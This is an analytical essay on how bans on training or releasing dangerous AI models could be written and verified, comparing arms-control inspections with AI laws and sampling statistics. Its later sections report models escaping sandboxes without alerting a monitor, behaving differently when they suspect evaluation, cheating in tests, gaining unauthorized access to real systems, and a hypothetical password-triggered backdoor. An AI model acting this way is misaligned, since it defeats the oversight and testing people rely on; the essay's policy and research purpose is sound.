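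The Americans had the harder job because Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, was still assembling the lawful SS-25. The two missiles had very similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters. The inspectors could weigh and measure railcars and use an X-ray machine to find the length of the stage inside. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

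The two sides disagreed over even this limited inspection. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that when the Americans declared the X-ray system ready, the Soviets disputed this and raised concerns about its operating limits. They later complained that its images were several centimeters larger than the agreement allowed. After talks, the Americans changed the equipment and procedures, and the scanning went ahead.

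The treaty banned production, but inspectors checked compliance by watching what left the factory. This worked because a missile has to leave the plant to be useful, and it is too big to leave unnoticed. Negotiators knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations elsewhere. The gate inspections ended on May 31, 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* states that from 2014 the US government reported that Russia was violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile.

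### A development ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a training ban without verification. It forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It allows defensive research, which can look much like weapons work, and it has no inspection system.

The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in a history quoted by Coe and Vaynman, write that doubts about whether the program had ended lasted through the 1990s. Even so, the United States opposed adding inspections in 1991, mainly to protect its biodefense work from foreign inspectors.

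An unverified ban may still have value even if one state commits a large violation. The convention may have persuaded other states not to start programs, and it gave everyone a rule to cite once the Soviet program came to light. But it gave complying states no way to find out whether a rival was violating it. A training ban that relied on developers' promises would leave honest developers equally unable to check on their rivals.

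### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman explain these outcomes with a model of two states. One could arm in secret, and the other wants to stop it. The first state will keep a deal only if cheating is likely enough to come to light. In slightly simplified notation, their condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here *k* is the cost of trying to arm, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the cheater gains by succeeding instead of being punished, *S* is the largest reward the other state could offer for compliance, and δ discounts the future. A successful attempt also becomes known, so the bracketed term is the total chance that the cheater loses the reward.

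The following example uses invented numbers, leaves out *k*, and sets *G* at four times *S*. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, a deal needs τ to be at least one third. If the chance is 20%, τ must be at least three quarters. States therefore need much better monitoring for weapons that a cheater can build quickly.

Monitoring can also reveal other secrets. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If they learn too much, their state would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. In SALT I, satellites alone provided enough monitoring. Under the INF Treaty, the gate inspections gave the Americans enough information without exposing the rest of the Soviet plant.

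Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain did not want inspectors because they would have discovered how low its military stocks were.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him. The United States took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, but Saddam feared that the inspections would help his enemies overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. An AI developer that refuses inspectors may be hiding a forbidden model, but it may also be protecting trade secrets or avoiding embarrassment. The Soviet general Sergei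 Akhromeyev gave embarrassment as a reason when he objected that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame".

The theory fits these cases well, although it is easier to call a trade-off mild after states have signed. The Biological Weapons Convention fits less well, because states signed it without the monitoring they should have needed under the theory. The Soviet violation suggests that states can sign a treaty that doesn't work.

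### Where AI models differ from missiles

By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, pretraining a leading model resembles building a battleship because it is slow and hard to hide. It also resembles making aircraft in the 1930s, because the same site can produce lawful or banned models, just as one factory could make airliners or bombers. Fine-tuning, which may not need a large site, is harder still to monitor.

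Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That ban would have been easier to check, but it would have sacrificed the vehicles' economic value. A limit on every large training run would likewise be easier to check but would sacrifice economic value. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma in which states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

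Inspectors also can't distinguish models by a measurement like the 20-centimeter difference between the two missile stages. A model that copies itself and a retrained version that doesn't can have weights files of exactly the same size. An inspector has to run them to tell them apart, which takes far more access than standing at a gate. Some proposed methods of inspecting data centers are designed to reduce that access, but inspectors would still have to establish more than an object's length.

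Several of the treaties relied on weapons having to be tested outdoors, where other countries could observe them. Harold Brown, a US defense secretary, testified in 1979 that a missile system needs 20 to 30 tests before its owner can rely on it, and that the other side can observe enough of them to learn what the system does. An AI developer can run thousands of tests indoors, out of outsiders' view. AI development therefore has no equivalent of the field test, the stage at which the ABM Treaty's ban on development began to apply.

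Comparing an unreleased model to a stored missile is the most misleading of these comparisons for a release ban. SALT I could leave stored missiles unrestricted because a missile in a warehouse does nothing. A developer may use an unreleased model internally every day, so for its own purposes the model is already deployed. The chips that run the model would be a closer equivalent of a launcher, and the developer needs them whether or not it has customers.

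Copying makes a ban on dangerous models even harder to verify. The superpowers would have needed a factory to replace the missiles they destroyed under the INF Treaty. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, so watching a developer delete one set does little to show that no others remain. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides already have many. A ban on a dangerous model is a limit of zero, and a single hidden copy is enough to give its holder the banned capability.

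The scale at which AI models are used, however, partly favors a release ban. A few extra launchers would have changed little under SALT I, whereas one released model can serve millions of people, so a single breach could do great harm. But a company can't do that secretly, so the breaches that matter most for mass misuse are also the easiest to notice, just as battleships were hard to hide.

These treaties were agreements between rival states, each of which feared that inspectors would help the other win a war. A government regulating its own companies has much less reason to fear inspections. It can inspect them, demand records and punish people who lie, while protecting trade secrets by law. The treaty record is therefore a better guide to what the United States and China could verify about each other than to what either could require of a developer at home.

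## Writing a release ban and checking it from outside

A government can inspect its own companies in ways that a rival state cannot, but the main attraction of a release ban is that anyone who can buy access to a model can check part of it. Outsiders can do this only if the ban specifies an act they can notice and a behavior they can test for. Lawmakers have defined the act fairly well but have hardly tried to define the behavior.

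### What counts as release

Opening a public API and publishing weights are releases under any sensible definition. It is harder to decide whether access for chosen partners, government customers or foreign affiliates counts as a release, or whether a product with the model hidden inside it does.

A drafter could start from the definition of deployment in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Under it, a developer deploys a model by acting to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it "outside the custody of the developer". This covers partners and governments as well as the public, and the bill explicitly includes open-source releases. But a company could argue that a model offered through an API never leaves its custody, since the weights stay on the developer's machines. A court would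 probably reject this, because the bill treats providing access as something different from selling. A drafter can avoid the argument by forbidding access by anyone outside the developer, wherever the weights are.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, does roughly that. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so giving a model to an independent safety tester does not count as deployment. If a ban used this definition, someone would have to check the primary purpose of access, because a company could call its first fifty customers evaluators, collect their comments, and let them run their businesses on the model. Giving Mythos Preview to partners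 who used it to look for flaws in their own software would count as deployment on a fair reading, because any evaluation of the model they did was incidental.

The European Union's AI Act takes its vocabulary from product law. Article 5 prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of certain AI systems. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies the system in the EU in the course of business, whether or not the customer pays. Putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use, as Kwon and Casper point out, so Article 5 covers more than release. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) lists several of the banned systems, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and databases of faces scraped from the internet. Because Article 5 applies to systems and not models, a company may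 still sell a general-purpose model that a customer could turn into a social-scoring system.

The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes. An agreement between rival states could hardly include the same exemption, because each side worries most about the other government's models. A government that runs its own copy of a model on classified computers is separate from the developer, so a release ban can cover it with the same wording as any other customer. But outsiders might not be able to detect a breach on those computers.

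Sharing a model with affiliates is harder to classify. If every foreign subsidiary counts as an outsider, a company with laboratories in London and California breaches the ban whenever researchers at the two sites share a model. If no subsidiary counts, the parent can give the model to one abroad to sell there. The territorial limits of state laws add to the problem. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's act has no express territorial limit, though California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state. A workable rule might treat the corporate group as one developer and hold the parent responsible for a release by any member in any country.

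A developer can also sell products built on a model it restricts. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organizations direct access to Mythos 5.1, the September 2026 successor to Mythos 5, but it also uses the model to power Claude Security, a product available to every customer on its Enterprise plan. Those customers benefit from Mythos 5.1 but can't send it whatever they like. A clause limited to direct access would miss such products, while one that covers indirect access would require testing the product, because that is what is being sold.

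### From unreasonable risk to a listed behavior

Two American legislatures have passed general bans on releasing dangerous models, and neither ban survives. California's SB 1047, from 2024, would have forbidden a developer to make a covered model available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban would also have applied to most of the developer's own use of the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

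New York got further with its RAISE Act. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, developers also had to put safeguards in place before deployment.

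But Hochul had signed on the condition that lawmakers amend the act, and on March 27, 2026 she approved amendments that removed the prohibition. They also removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Cooley explains most of the changes as an effort to align New York's law with SB 53, which requires developers to publish and report information but does not forbid them to release a dangerous model.

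Alignment with California is a reason for dropping the ban, but it doesn't show whether the ban would have worked. Outsiders would have struggled to enforce it. To prove a breach, the state would have had to estimate the chance that a release would lead to a hundred casualties and persuade a court that this chance was unreasonable. An outsider could not settle either question by buying an account and using the model. Courts do judge unreasonable risk in negligence cases, but usually after an accident. An advantage of the ban was that it covered dangers nobody had thought to list, and a company that knew of one could not have excused itself by pointing to a test it had passed.

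Its replacement requires much less. Both states now define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, and the lawyer Michael Borgia told the Cybersecurity Law Report that these words let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial. Large developers must describe how they handle the remaining risks. Randolph and Rotenberg argue that an assessment has no real consequence unless it can end in a decision not to go ahead, and neither act meets that standard.

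| Text | Acts covered | What makes the act unlawful | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Commercial or public availability, and most of the developer's own use | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act as first signed (New York, 2025) | Deployment, including most of the developer's own use | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Ban removed in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | Not filing a disclosure statement or paying a fee | Takes effect in January 2027 |
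| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Availability to third parties | Not publishing the required report | In force |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Access outside the developer's custody | Not taking part in a federal testing program | Proposed |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Placing on the market, putting into service, use | A listed practice, such as social scoring | In force |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, which a developer can avoid by joining the testing program and handing over what the Secretary of Energy asks for, possibly including the weights. The bill does not forbid any behavior or require a model to pass the tests, so a company could release a model immediately after it did terribly in every one. A ban of this kind is easy to enforce, since officials can see whether a developer has joined, and it would give the government a great deal of information.

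The bill does define some behaviors so that the program can collect data on them. Those definitions are reasonable for organizing research, but they would be a very poor basis for fines. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, covers a chatbot that answers in 200 words when its user asked for 100. "Scheming behavior" includes hiding true capabilities and objectives, which nobody can establish from a model's answers alone.

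The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *The FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) counts a model's deception of its developer as a safety incident only when it happens "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". This is sensible for incident reports, since developers would otherwise have to report every safety test that succeeded in eliciting deception. But a release ban that used the same words would exclude most of an inspector's evidence, because that evidence comes from such evaluations.

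A clause that outsiders could test might prohibit developers from giving anyone outside their corporate group access to a model, directly or through a product, if the model as supplied carries out a cyberattack on request in more than 1 in 1,000 trials under the conditions in the schedule. It would include an exception for defenders. Drafters of the schedule must then settle two seemingly technical questions whose answers decide most cases.

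The ban's schedule has to specify how much effort testers may put into eliciting the dangerous behavior. In December 2025 the British government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the institute's testers had found some way around the safeguards of every system they examined. If the schedule allowed unlimited elicitation, it would probably ban every model capable of the behavior. But the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The schedule can therefore set a budget, such as 40 hours' work by two skilled people with no inside knowledge, and testers can check what the model does within it. Any such budget is arbitrary and will need raising as attackers get better tools.

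The testing budget should be larger for open weights and should include retraining. Anyone who downloads the model has unlimited time to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot add a filter later. The test also has to come before publication, because a model found in breach after publication cannot be withdrawn.

A release ban also has to specify which runs count. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a test of whether models could escape a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without alerting an automated monitor. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, it succeeded in about 16%. A rule with a limit of 30% would therefore permit or forbid the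 same model depending on whether refusals count.

### Buying access and fixing the test

The inspector begins by opening ordinary paid accounts under names the developer will not recognize, because a developer could serve a more careful version of the model to anyone it took for an inspector. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that detected the official laboratory test and reduced emissions while it ran. Researchers discovered this by measuring emissions on the road. An AI inspector can likewise check the version that ordinary customers get by spreading requests across many accounts, several countries and the cloud companies that resell the model.

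Developers commonly forbid customers from attacking their safeguards and close the accounts of those who try. They have good reason to, because they can't tell an inspector who asks a model for help with a cyberattack from a criminal who does the same. The ban should protect registered inspectors from lawsuits and specify whether a test ends when the developer closes the inspector's account. Suspending a user after five suspicious requests is a real safeguard, but a determined criminal would open another account, so the inspector should probably do the same and report how many accounts the test required.

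An inspector cannot check a restricted model by buying access anonymously. Nobody gets direct access to Mythos 5.1 without vetting, and the vetting identifies the inspector. A domestic regulator can demand an account by law or question the partners who have access, but a rival state can do neither.

Before running any trials, the inspector writes down the product and version, its settings and tools, the wording of the requests, the number of attempts, and what counts as success. For the cyberattack clause, the targets would be computers that the inspector owns and has set up to look like someone else's, so that a successful attack harms nobody. The inspector can publish the method but has to keep the exact requests secret, because a developer that saw them could train the model to refuse those and little else. The inspector can also leave a sealed copy of the test with a court or another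 neutral party beforehand, in case someone later claims that the test was changed to get a result.

### Checking that the model stays the same

A customer can learn little from a product's name about what is running behind it. The developer may have retrained the model, compressed it to save money, changed its standing instructions or adjusted a filter. An inspection may take weeks, and if one of these changes happens halfway through, the inspector is left with incomplete tests of two different products.

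Statistical tests can detect many such changes without access to the weights. A model's answers vary between requests, but in a characteristic pattern. Suppose the inspector asks for a random number between 1 and 100, and the model answers 42 in 300 of the first 1,000 requests. A month later, it answers 42 in only 240 of 1,000. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the inspector pools all 2,000 answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 1,000 and compares how often 42 appears in each. If the inspector repeats this 10,000 times, only about 30 of the shuffles will show a gap of 60 or more in either direction, so something has very likely changed.

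A practical test would use many prompts and compare whole passages of text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied such a test to companies that sold access to Meta's open-weight Llama models. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. The researchers could run the genuine weights themselves, but an inspector of a closed model can only compare today's answers with earlier ones, or one account's answers with another's.

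Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly signal a change about 18 times a year. Lowering that rate to 1 in 10,000 cuts the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 4%, but the test will then miss smaller changes.

A signal shows that the service has changed but not why. The cause could be new weights or a new sentence in the standing instructions. The inspector can then ask the developer, or start again. The absence of a signal is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a developer could retrain a model to carry out attacks whenever a request contains a certain password, and its answers about random numbers, or nearly anything else, might stay the same.

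The law also has to specify which changes to a model cancel an earlier pass. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper note that the developer decides what is material. A release ban could avoid some of this discretion by stating that any further training, or any loosening of a safeguard that covers the listed behavior, cancels the pass.

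### How many trials are enough

If each trial has the same chance *p* of showing the behavior, and the trials are independent, then *n* trials all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the inspector has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case in 1,000 trials and a 95% chance in 3,000. If 3,000 trials produce no cases, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* on the rate when *n* trials produce no cases. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 2.996/*n* when *p* is small.

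| True rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cases a day in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |

The behavior in the last row, which appears once in 10 million requests, would still occur 100 times a day on a service handling a billion requests daily, but an inspector running 3,000 trials would have about a 0.03% chance of seeing it. If each trial costs a dollar, most regulators could afford 3,000 trials on one model but not 30 million. Sampling from outside is good at catching common behaviors, but it cannot certify that a rare one is absent.

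Those daily figures assume that every request gives the model a chance to misbehave, which is seldom true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much this assumption affects the measured rate. The company searched about 481 million transcripts of its models at work, mostly from training and testing. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude. The search found four cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to other people's real systems, or about 1 in 120 million. But all four came from cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic's first search for such tests covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, or 1 in 47,000.

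An outsider who somehow recreated those conditions and ran 3,000 trials would have had about a 6% chance of seeing one. Someone testing with ordinary requests would have had almost no chance. A developer's records are a far bigger sample than an inspector can collect, but still an imperfect one, since Anthropic's own first search missed some of the relevant transcripts, including the fourth case.

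The drafter also has to say what result proves a breach. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the inspector runs 3,000 trials. A model at the limit would show three cases on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. Seven or more cases are therefore good evidence of a breach, zero cases are good evidence of compliance, and one to six are inconclusive. If the rule treats a single case as a breach, a model with a tenth of the permitted rate will fail about a quarter of the time. With 30,000 trials, the inconclusive range is narrower relative to the expected count, running from 21 cases to 39. An inspector could start with 3,000 trials and run more only if the first result is unclear.

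All of this assumes that trials are independent, which they rarely are. If an inspector runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results, so the 3,000 trials provide less information than 3,000 independent ones. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* measures how similar the results within a scenario are. With *m* = 100 and *r* = 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and a clean result supports a limit of about 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 1,000. AISI listed the small number of scenarios as a limitation of one of its earlier evaluations. Inventing new scenarios takes people time, whereas repeating runs takes little effort, so inspectors will always be tempted to report the total number of runs rather than the corrected one.

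For dangerous behavior that users request, the limit may be too lenient, because attackers can repeat a request. Someone who sends the same request 1,000 times to a model that complies once in 1,000 times on average has a 63% chance of getting what they want. This is a reason to measure how much a persistent user can obtain in a day, taking account suspensions into account, instead of the rate of compliance per request.

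After the trials, the inspector reports the dates, accounts, conditions, number of trials, number of cases, and identity check results. A bare "pass" would not show whether the inspector ran 300 trials or 300,000. The developer will want to dispute any cases, and a transcript on an inspector's computer is easy to forge, so the ban can require developers to keep logs for a fixed period and produce the entries that match the inspector's requests. Inspectors should also send the developer any working jailbreak before publishing the report, and leave it out of the public version.

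### Filters and private endpoints

As with Fable 5, a clean report on Fable 5.2 covers the filtered product, not the underlying weights. Mowshowitz (2026) confirms in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's latest pair is again a single model. If a clause applies to the model "as supplied", Fable 5.2 complies when its result is clean. That is the right outcome, because customers are getting a safer product.

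A developer can loosen a filter in an afternoon, with less effort than retraining a model, and has commercial reasons to do so. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters on Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests, and said it had already adjusted them to do so less often than Fable 5's filters did at launch. Customers who lose work to false alarms will press for looser filters. Even reasonable adjustments could make a recent inspection out of date.

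Private endpoints are a larger gap. Big customers, partners and governments may have private access to a model, with different safeguards or weights, and this access need not appear on the public price list. Testing the public service reveals nothing about these endpoints. A regulator could require developers to register every outside party with private access, and then question those parties or test through their accounts. New York's amended act will produce a public list of developers, which is a start, but Kwon and Casper point out that registering developers does not identify their systems. Rival states would also have to trust each other's registers, since neither could check that the other's was complete. In practice, a release ban between states would therefore mostly restrict public release, whatever its wording.

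### Models that notice the test

The sampling arithmetic also assumes that a model behaves the same way for an inspector as for everyone else. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, undermines this assumption. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs, a version of Mythos 5.2 that the institute tested before release considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation gives a model the opportunity to misbehave and records what it does. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

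The 96% counts runs in which the model considered the possibility, including any in which it then dismissed it and carried on as before. The figure also doesn't establish a trend by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites about 29% for Mythos Preview, but that figure comes from Anthropic's own tests, which may not resemble AISI's. It is also an average, which is more worrying for an inspector because suspicion rose in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy, the ones a red line would most likely concern.

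There is one comparison across models on a single scale. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and scored each transcript from its behavioral audit on whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes the company for not estimating which way the choices shifted or by how much, which an inspector would need to know.

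Two experiments from November 2026 offer some evidence, though they seem at first to disagree. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the situation was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative.

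Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was for changed its results greatly, while telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Naming the wrong purpose moved results in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

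The two may be compatible, since peralice's added line nearly gave away the test's purpose. If so, inspectors should worry more about whether a model can guess what a test measures than about whether it suspects a test. The errors could also make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks a cyberattack request is a harmless exercise may comply where it would have refused a real criminal, and its developer would then face an undeserved accusation. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the model had been told it was in a simulation.

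If Fable 5.2's fivefold drop applied to the listed behavior, a clean result from 3,000 trials would rule out rates above 1 in 1,000 in tests, but in ordinary use it would rule out only rates above about 1 in 200. An inspector could make up for this by running five times as many trials. But no number of trials would catch a model that recognized every test and behaved perfectly in each.

An outside inspector has an advantage over a laboratory because its requests arrive through the same connection as everyone else's, so the model can recognize a test only from its content. The inspector can make tests resemble real work by including long files, irrelevant errors and a forbidden shortcut that nobody points out, or it can replay tasks that real customers have agreed to share. But developers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the inspector may never learn that the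 model recognized the test. AISI had earlier access than any customer, and its sandbox tests used a version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off. Even with that access, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that oversight can no longer rely mainly on tests before release, and should shift towards gradual release, live monitoring and incident response. For a release ban, the cheapest way to do this is to set up an office that takes customer complaints and can demand the matching logs from the developer. A billion requests a day, most of them from ordinary use rather than tests, are a far larger sample than any inspector could pay for.

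## Writing a training ban for behavior that shows only after training

An inspector enforcing a release ban can test the finished model. Under a training ban, a developer needs to know whether a training run is lawful before starting it, when there is no model to test. For example, if the law bans training models that self-replicate, a company planning a new coding assistant can describe its data, methods and budget in advance, but it usually learns whether the assistant copies itself only by testing the result. If the ban punishes every company whose model turns out to replicate, it will punish some that could not have known, but an exception for companies that did not know would excuse nearly all of them.

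### How well developers can forecast

Developers can forecast a model's loss, the average error in its predictions, well from the size of the planned training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, explains that this method does not work for individual abilities, because they can appear suddenly.

Researchers have had some success in predicting when an ability will appear during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) fixed its forecasting rule in advance and applied it to ten new runs of a kind it had not used before. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten. This is encouraging, but a rule that is right only three-quarters of the time would still get all ten right about one time in 18. Such forecasts help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but a ban on starting one needs a forecast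 based on the plan alone.

The most direct test of that kind of forecast is *Alignment Forecasting*, by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehavior before and after, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some datasets had a deliberate flaw in one subject. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer can start to misbehave in other ways too. A forecaster sees the data and a description of the model and estimates the probability that training will significantly increase a given misbehavior.

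Leading AI models did little better than guessing when simply asked for a forecast. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the misbehavior increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Models that forecast the effects of their own training scored 0.448.

Splitting up the task gave better forecasts. One AI system searches the dataset for anything that might corrupt a model, and another rates how strongly and how broadly the data push towards misbehavior. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the misbehavior appeared in other models and how often the target model already shows it. This forecaster scored 0.801, and it was right 69.7% of the time on a set of cases in which half showed the increase.

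A regulator that used the forecaster to license training runs would still make many mistakes. The misbehavior increased in about 22% of the original test cases. If 1,000 license applications had the same share of dangerous runs, and the forecaster were right 69.7% of the time about dangerous and harmless runs alike, the regulator would refuse 153 of the 220 dangerous runs and approve 67. It would also refuse 236 of the 780 harmless runs, so about 60% of its refusals would be mistaken.

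Licensing a large training run would probably be harder than this. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, on datasets of about 1,000 examples. They did not test pretraining or reinforcement learning. They also measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a bad answer on a test may not act that way when it has a network connection.

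Reading the training data more closely may not help much. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither leading models nor human annotators could reliably spot the signals in the data that later produced biased or unsafe behavior. Monitoring the training run is not much better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a model that uses measurements taken during training to predict reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating at the task. Its predictions scored 0.82 on the same scale. Results can also vary between runs, so a forecast based on a single run is uncertain.

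Forecasts of this quality could help a regulator decide which training runs to watch closely, but they are much too weak a basis for deciding who goes to prison or whether a company may start a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Drafters have therefore tied their bans to the developer's purpose, the behavior once it appears, or the size of the run.

### A ban on building for a purpose

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense to "make or adapt a thing for use" in creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images. The thing can be a program, a file or a service. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply it is also an offense. The section therefore bans both training and release, and it also covers people who keep a forbidden model that someone else made. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offense with the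 consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too.

The important words are "for use". Someone who trains a downloaded image model on abuse images has adapted it for use in making more of them, but a company that trains a general image model has made it for use in producing pictures of all kinds, even if a determined user could get abuse images out of it. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* supports this reading, saying that the offense "will not criminalise AI developers" and is meant for people who optimize models to produce abuse images. But the factsheet does not bind courts, and the section does not specify whether the forbidden use has to be the model's main one.

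The purpose test suits this crime because offenders leave evidence of their purpose. They train models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of one child, and some sell the results. The factsheet mentions an anonymous webpage with links to models depicting 128 named victims. A prosecutor who finds such a training set on a suspect's computer does not need to run the model or estimate how often it produces illegal images.

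People who possess or supply a generator have a defense if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. People who received one without asking for it also have a defense if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defense covers making or adapting a generator. Other defenses protect the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and people who act to prevent or investigate crime. Internet providers that only carry or store other people's files have a separate exemption, but a hosting company loses it if the company learns what a file is and does not promptly remove it.

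Safety testers needed their own exemption. British law already prohibited creating or possessing the images, so a developer whose test produced one could have committed a crime. A government announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, acknowledges that this liability had kept developers from testing their models. The 2026 act therefore lets ministers authorize organizations to possess generators for purposes such as testing. The factsheet's description of this power mentions only possession, so a researcher who wanted to train a forbidden model to study it might need wider permission.

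The act became law on April 29, 2026, but most of it takes effect only when ministers appoint a date. The first provisions took effect on June 29, and the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) does not list this offense among them. The government's online copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as prospective in late August, along with the matching offenses for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The government has moved faster on a related offense, which covers tools that make fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it in October.

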